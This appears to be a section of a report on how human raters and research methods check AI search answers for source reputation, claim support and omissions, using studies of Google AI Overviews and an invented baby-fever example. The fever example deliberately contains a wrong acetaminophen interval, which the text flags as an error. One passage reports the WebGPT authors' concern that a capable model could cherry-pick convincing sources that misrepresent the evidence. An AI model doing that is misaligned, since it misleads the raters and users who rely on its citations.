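### Google's account of the ratings

Google has defended its AI ratings much as it has defended its search ratings. It told Alba that some workers who worried about accuracy may have been rating tone, presentation or other attributes. It also said that ratings "don't directly impact the output of our models" and that it had other ways to promote accuracy. In 2024 it said the ratings, taken together, were a helpful measure of how well its systems worked.

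At least some raters were judging accuracy under these conditions. Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* reports that GlobalLogic's raters assessed truthfulness, among other factors, and under the Bard instructions, raters had to consider misleading information even when rating helpfulness. Other tasks, such as comparing the style of two poems, don't require checking sources.

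Google may also need fewer human ratings in future. WIRED reported in September 2025 that internal documents seemed to show GlobalLogic using its raters' work to train a system that could rate answers automatically. In 2026, Google also advertised for an engineer to build AI-based raters. An automated rater trained on quick human judgements can't learn from careful source checks unless someone records those checks.

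Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Integrates Core Search Signals Into AI Experiences* (2026) reports a more recent account, by Google's Robby Stein, of how the company finds mistakes in AI answers. He said Google runs many types of questions through the system and checks the results, but he didn't say whether people or software do the checking. When an answer goes wrong, his team looks at the link and asks why the system chose it. The team also reads reports from users, who can mark an answer with a thumbs down.

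User reports help identify mistakes that people notice, but they are much less useful for believable errors, because someone who trusts a wrong drug dose has no reason to complain.

Stein said a mistake could arise when a widely used review and the manufacturer disagree about a product. Google's search raters partly resolve such conflicts by believing reputable independent sources over what a company says about itself. This works well for judging whether a shop is honest or a battery lasts as long as advertised, but badly for the battery's listed capacity, which the manufacturer should know better than a reviewer. A rater of AI answers has to decide which kind of claim they are checking.

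### Published methods for judging cited answers

Researchers have published their own instructions for judging answers that cite sources. The older instructions show that a source's reputation can be an entirely separate question from **claim support**, which is whether the cited page says what the answer attributes to it.

Google researchers designed a test called Attributable to Identified Sources, which Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) described in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. The person judging a sentence first decides whether it is understandable and, if it is, whether the source supports all of it. If the sentence passes, a reader should be able to put "According to this source" in front of it and agree with the result.

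This test is clear and useful, but a false claim passes it if the source makes the same claim. For example, "According to this shop, its drops cure fever" is true if the shop says so, even if the drops don't work. The researchers deliberately measured attribution rather than truth, so someone else has to judge whether the source is trustworthy.

OpenAI used a broader method for WebGPT, an experimental model that searched the web and quoted pages in its answers (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, *WebGPT*, 2021). People read two answers to the same question. For each answer, they rated the trustworthiness of its sources and marked how well those sources supported each claim, and then they compared the two answers. Comparing answers can also expose an omission if one includes an important point that the other lacks.

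Nakano and colleagues saw a weakness in relying on the references a model supplies. A sufficiently capable model could pick sources that people find convincing even if they misrepresent the evidence as a whole. Checking each link would not reveal this, because every source might be respectable and every quotation correct. The rater would have to look for evidence the model left out.

The 2026 projects by Goldfarb and colleagues and by Einarsson and colleagues differ in how much they cover reputation and claim support (see the table below). Google's FACTS Grounding test, which the company mentioned in its reply to Engadget, measures whether an answer is accurate "with respect to given inputs" and detailed enough to be useful.

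| Method | Claim support | The source's reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Rashkin and colleagues (2021) | Yes, for every part of the sentence | No |
| Nakano and colleagues (2021) | Yes, for each claim | Yes, as a rating of trustworthiness |
| Bard instructions that Alba described (2023) | Raters look for verifiable evidence | No instruction reported |
| FACTS Grounding (2024) | Yes, against the material supplied | No |
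| Goldfarb and colleagues (2026) | No | Partly, through the type of source and state control |
| Einarsson and colleagues (2026) | Partly, through a check for invented information | Yes, reviewers flag sources they distrust |

Newer methods are not always more complete, since WebGPT's raters judged both sources and claims as early as 2021. But a trustworthiness rating is weaker than Google's reputation research if raters can give it without leaving the page to find evidence, as the students did when they trusted a website because of its ".org" address.

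### A health answer with three links

An invented example shows what each kind of check can find. Suppose a parent asks how to treat a baby's fever, and an AI model replies with three claims and a link for each:

1. Offer regular feeds so that the baby doesn't become dehydrated. The link leads to a children's hospital.
2. Give acetaminophen, also known as paracetamol, every two hours. The link leads to an article by a doctor in an online health magazine.
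3. Herbal drops will bring the fever down within an hour. The link leads to a shop that sells the drops.

The answer has three faults. Two hours is too short a gap between doses of acetaminophen, the shop's claim is baseless, and an important warning is missing.

The rater researches reputation first. In one search for the hospital's name, excluding its own website, the rater finds that a society of pediatricians recommends its advice. The rater then searches once for the magazine and, because the doctor is the content creator, once for the doctor. Both have good reputations among medical experts. For the shop, the rater first finds only blogs that repeat its advertising. After adding the word "reviews" to the search, the rater finds a news report that a health regulator has warned parents about the drops.

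After five searches, the rater knows to distrust the third claim but has also found good reasons to trust the magazine and its doctor. The rater might now accept the dangerous advice about acetaminophen more readily.

**Checking claim support** needs no searches, because the rater only has to open the three links. The hospital's page does recommend regular feeds. The magazine article gives a minimum of four hours between doses, so the answer misstates a good source. The shop's page matches what the answer attributes to it. A rater who checked only claim support would catch the wrong interval but approve the drops.

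**To look for omissions**, the rater does one more search in neutral words, such as [fever in babies when to call a doctor], and chooses a page by a medical society. The page advises parents to get medical help right away if a baby younger than three months has a temperature of 38°C (100.4°F) or higher. The answer left this out, although it may be the most important thing for the parent to know.

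| Fault | Reputation research (5 searches) | Claim support (no searches) | Omissions (1 search) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acetaminophen every two hours | Misses it, because the magazine and doctor are reputable | Catches it | Catches it if the society's page gives the interval |
| Herbal drops | Catches it | Misses it, because the shop does make the claim | May raise doubts, if the society doesn't recommend them |
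| No warning about very young babies | Misses it | Catches it only if a linked page has the warning and the rater reads that far | Catches it |

None of the three checks reliably finds all the faults by itself. Together they take six searches, and the rater might open nine pages, three cited by the answer and one from each search. At two minutes for each search and one for each cited page, the work takes 15 minutes, which equals the reduced GlobalLogic limit and is five times the shortest Bard deadline. Two minutes is optimistic, because one of Wineburg and McGrew's professional fact checkers needed about that long for a fairly easy website. If the task contains two answers with different links, the time could double.

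The number of reputation searches depends on how many websites and authors an answer cites, not on how many claims it makes. Three claims from the hospital would have needed only one search, while an answer that cited ten unfamiliar websites would need at least ten.

A rater with only three minutes would probably do best to start by checking the answer for omissions. In this example, the rater can find the missing warning, and perhaps the correct interval, on one reliable page about the subject, which is more than five searches for reputation information achieved. This works because medical societies have written extensively about fever in babies, and a rater can recognise them as suitable sources. It would work less well for an obscure product or a local charity, where nobody has written a standard account and the rater has to find out who is making the claim.

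If the magazine itself had printed the wrong interval, the search for omissions would also be the only check that could catch the error. The answer would pass the other two checks because the source would have a good reputation and would support the claim.

If a task asked for Page Quality ratings of the answer's three links, the hospital and the magazine could both earn High, and the shop should get Lowest. Those ratings would be correct, but they would not reveal the wrong interval, because that mistake is in the answer and not on the magazine's page. A Needs Met rater who discovered the mistake should choose Fails to Meet, since the advice could harm a child. Under the Block Content instructions, the rater could not open the magazine article to check the interval and would have to find the correct one through a separate search.

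## Source quality and accuracy in AI Overviews

A reputable source does not guarantee a reliable generative answer. In the invented fever example, the AI model cited a good magazine but got the dosing interval wrong. *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, by Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, reports the same kind of fault in real AI Overviews, which cited fairly credible websites on average, although the cited pages did not support about one claim in nine.

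### How Google chooses and checks sources

In November 2026, Google published an explanation for website owners. Google's *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features* covers both AI Overviews and AI Mode, a separate version of Google Search in which people can hold a longer conversation with an AI model. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews*, quotes the main steps:

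1. Google ranks pages for the query, checks that they are relevant, and gives the model snippets from them.
2. The model may run related searches to find pages about different parts of the question. Google calls this "query fan-out".
3. The model writes an answer based on the results, then cites and links to pages that support it.
4. Google decides which supporting links to show and how. It balances relevance and quality signals from its ranking systems with a clear layout and a diverse set of sources.

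Reputation research may influence the first step indirectly, because Google trains several of its ranking systems on raters' scores. It has less bearing on the third step, in which a model can misread a good page. A short snippet might also leave out a condition that appears elsewhere on the page, such as that a dose applies only to adults. Nikola Todorovic, an engineering director for Google Search, says the model can also use more context from the pages. It could still miss the condition.

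Google's document also covers checks before a response appears and evaluation afterwards. Human raters help test changes to the system. According to Search Engine Journal, Todorovic said on a Google podcast that AI features "absolutely" go through the same process as other search changes. Senior staff review the results of raters' side-by-side comparisons and can send a change back to fix a "really bad pattern of losses", even if the change improves the overall score.

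This review partly addresses the worry that an average will hide rare but serious mistakes. But the reviewers depend on raters to notice those mistakes, and raters who rate an overview only on Needs Met don't have to research its sources.

### The errors of May 2024

Soon after Google launched AI Overviews in the United States in May 2024, users shared answers that recommended eating rocks and putting glue on pizza. The rock advice came from a satirical article, and the glue advice came from an old joke on Reddit.

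Liz Reid, Google's head of Search, responded that overviews generally don't "make things up in the ways that other LLM products might", according to Search Engine Land. (LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of AI that writes the answers.) She blamed the mistakes on misread queries and nuances of language, and on a lack of good information about some topics. Google also said that some people had tried to produce odd results, and that overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets in its internal tests.

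Reputation research is well suited to catching errors like these. Both answers could have passed a check of whether their sources supported them, because the model had repeated what the sources said. But a rater who looked up who wrote the article about rocks would have learned that it was satire, even if another website had reprinted it. The rater might have found nothing about the Reddit user, but would have had no reason to treat an anonymous comment as expert cooking advice.

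Most people could spot these two mistakes without research. More believable mistakes from the same kinds of sources would be much harder to notice, so it matters how often overviews rely on those sources.

### How credible the cited websites are

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* covers 55,393 trending searches run from a server in Virginia between 13 March and 21 April 2026. Google showed an overview for 13.7% of them, but for 64.7% of those phrased as questions. The 7,583 overviews contained 61,212 links, a median of eight each.

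The researchers judged the websites using PC1, the score from 0 to 1 that combines several sets of expert ratings. Links in the overviews averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for the ordinary first-page results for the same searches. The overviews averaged higher in all 19 topics, although the difference was not statistically significant in three, which had few scored links.

About 30% of the websites cited in an overview did not appear on the first page of results. Links to these websites scored slightly higher than the other links, at 0.76 against 0.72.

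The overviews' advantage depends partly on how the researchers measured it. When they included only websites that Lasser's team had also rated, the gap in PC1 shrank from 0.12 to 0.008. Another measure, which estimates reliability from the links between news websites, showed no significant difference. The overviews probably scored higher mainly because they linked less often to low-scoring websites such as Facebook (0.41), and only slightly because they linked to better news sources.

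*Measuring Google AI Overviews* discusses an earlier study by Aral, Li and Zuo, which found that overviews cited less credible sources than ordinary search did. That study used broad credibility categories and a fixed list of queries, while Xu and his colleagues used a finer scale and trending searches. Each result could be right for the searches that team studied.

PC1 also has gaps, mainly for social platforms and companies' own websites, which are often the sources that most need reputation research. YouTube was the most cited website, with 5.5% of all links, ahead of the English Wikipedia with 4.4%. About 14% of the links led to social and video platforms. YouTube's reputation is little help in deciding whether to believe a particular video, so a rater would have to research the person who made it.

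Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews technology for children, was more critical in its July 2026 assessment, *Google Search*. It found that Google's AI answers gave forum and social media posts the same authority as medical institutions and peer-reviewed research, and concluded that the answers were "not safe enough to be kids' default answer machine".

This criticism can hold even if the average score is good. If an overview cites both a hospital and a forum post, the hospital raises the average, but a child may not know which to believe.

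### Whether the pages support the claims

Xu and his colleagues next tested whether the cited pages supported each overview's claims. They used an AI model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, to split each overview into individual claims. From an overview about the 2026 NFL Draft, for example, it extracted 13 claims, including the city, the dates and the starting time of each round. The model then compared each claim with the text of the cited pages and gave it one of five labels. The examples below come from *Measuring Google AI Overviews*.

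| Label | Meaning | Example of a claim | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page directly supports it | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for *Sinners* | 84.6% |
| Vague | The pages support it only in broader terms | The 2026 Oscars would end at around 10:30 p.m. | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The pages contradict each other | The film *Good Grief* dates from 2024 | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts it | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon | 2.7% |
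| Omitted | No cited page mentions it | The ticket seller AXS has tickets for the Coachella festival | 7.0% |

According to the page cited for Artemis II, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. A reader who saw only the overview would have had no hint of the mistake.

The last three labels cover 11.0% of the 98,020 claims. The median overview had support for 93% of its claims, but 58% of overviews contained at least one unsupported claim. A rater who checked one random claim in each overview would find a fault about one time in nine and would miss most of the flawed overviews.

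The 11% figure probably includes some claims that the cited pages did support. The researchers did not read the social and video pages that overviews cited, and 5,658 of the apparently unsupported claims came from overviews with at least one such link. If those pages supported all of these claims, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Some pages had also changed before the researchers saved them. Only 48% of claims on climate topics had support, largely because sites had updated their weather forecasts by then.

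The study may also have missed some errors. Two people checked 100 overviews and found that the AI model had extracted 1,379 claims but missed 273 facts. They also reviewed 100 of its verdicts on whether claims were supported and agreed with 98. In the other two, the model had overstated the support. Agreement was high, but the test included only 20 verdicts for each label. If even one in 20 of the claims labeled supported were actually unsupported, the true rate of unsupported claims would be about 15%.

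The sample also poorly covers the topics where mistakes do the most harm. More than half of the searches were about sports, while health accounted for 278 searches and only 74 overviews.

### Whether better sources bring better support

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* concludes that source quality and claim support are "largely independent". If so, a rater could learn almost nothing from a website's reputation about whether an overview had reported the site's content correctly. But the paper gives no correlation between source quality and claim support. The correlation of 0.31 that it reports is instead between claim support and how often overviews appear on a topic.

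Some of its figures suggest that the two may be related. The table shows eight of the 19 topics, including the five with the best claim support.

| Topic | Average PC1 of cited websites | Claims with support |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.77 | 91.8% |
| Business and finance | 0.75 | 91.4% |
| Hobbies and leisure | 0.74 | 91.4% |
| Health | 0.74 | 94.8% |
| Politics | 0.74 | 93.7% |
| Jobs and education | 0.69 | 87.7% |
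| Technology | 0.63 | 89.4% |
| Shopping | 0.62 | 85.9% |

The support figures for the last three topics leave out searches about things that change by the minute, such as school closures. Even so, these topics had the weakest sources and the weakest support in the table.

This pattern is only suggestive. Some topics had very few overviews (shopping had 23), and comparing topics can't show what happens within a single answer. A lot of careful writing about a subject could improve both figures by giving the model better websites to cite and clearer statements to repeat. A better test would compare source quality and claim support in each overview, which other researchers could do with the data Xu and his colleagues have published.

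Raters need to check that the cited sources support each claim, even if source quality and claim support are related. Science had the highest average source quality of any topic, yet about 8% of its claims lacked support, compared with about 5% in health. A rater who only checked that each cited website was trustworthy would miss these unsupported claims.

### Whether the answers are right

*The New York Times* and the AI startup Oumi measured accuracy more directly, using SimpleQA, a set of factual questions that OpenAI created to test AI models. The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) explains that trainers browsed the web to write the questions and answers. Oumi tested 4,326 searches in two rounds, before and after Google upgraded the model behind its overviews. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* gives the results in the first two rows below,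 and the last row follows from them.

| Measure | October 2025, Gemini 2 | February 2026, Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 85% | 91% |
| Correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support | 37% | 56% |
| Answers that were both correct and fully supported | 54% | 40% |

The overviews became more accurate but harder to verify, possibly because a newer model retains more information from its training and can answer correctly even when the pages it cites do not contain the answer. Todorovic acknowledged on the podcast that a model can name the capital of France without searching. A correct answer with poor links is still useful, but the reader cannot use those links to confirm it.

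The newspaper's examples show how different checks would work:

- **Bob Marley's home.** An overview said it became a museum in 1987, but the correct year was 1986. The cited pages either didn't support the date or conflicted with each other. Opening them would have given a rater reason to doubt the answer, and a further search could have settled it.
- **Yo-Yo Ma.** An overview said there was no record of the cellist's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, even though it linked to the organisation's website. The source was about as authoritative as possible for this question, so reputation research would not have helped. The rater needed to look for his name on the website.
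- **Dick Drago.** An overview gave the right age for his death but the wrong date. A rater who checked only the age might have approved the whole answer.

A Google spokesperson told The Deep View that the analysis had "serious holes" because it used one AI to grade another, relied on an old benchmark full of errors, and did not reflect what people search for.

The last objection is the strongest. SimpleQA asks for single facts, so the results are weak evidence of how accurately AI Overviews answer a parent's question about fever. Errors in the benchmark or the grading could also have affected the 91% figure, but they are a less convincing explanation for the rise in poorly supported answers, because Oumi used the same benchmark in both rounds.

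Oumi's 56% is compatible with the 11% in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*. The figures differ mainly because Oumi judged whole answers, while Xu and his colleagues judged single claims. When Xu and his colleagues counted whole overviews, 58% had at least one unsupported claim. The two teams used different questions and definitions, so the closeness of 56% and 58% may be a coincidence.

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* cites earlier work that found high rates of unsupported claims in AI search, including Liu, Zhang and Liang's *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023). It also cites a 2025 evaluation in which 50% to 90% of statements by several AI models with web access lacked full support from their sources. Google's overviews look much better by comparison, though the studies used different questions and standards.

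### Who checks the links

On its help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, Google warns that overviews "can and will make mistakes". It advises users to open the supporting links, try other search results and check important information in more than one place.

This is good advice, and a simple form of lateral reading, but overviews seem to make people less likely to visit other pages. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* cites a randomised experiment by Agarwal and Sen in which overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38%. Common Sense Media also objected that Google leaves children to evaluate sources while they are still learning how.

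Raters could do this checking for users, but it would take much longer than most reported task limits. A typical overview has eight links and 12 claims, and a typical health overview has 11 links. Researching the reputations of eight unfamiliar websites at two minutes each would take 16 minutes, and the rater would still have to check the claims.

Experience would save raters some time, because the 100 most cited websites accounted for 57% of the links. But more than half of all the cited websites appeared only once in 40 days, so raters would keep coming across websites they had never researched.

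Overviews also change quickly. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* compared overviews shown for the same search on different days and found identical text in only 0.06% of comparisons. On average, only about 16% of the pages cited in either version appeared in both. Trending topics probably change faster than most, but Google would still find it hard to reuse ratings of overviews as it reuses ratings of web pages. A rater's research on a website's reputation can remain useful the next time the website appears, but someone has to check again whether the cited pages support an overview's claims whenever the overview changes.
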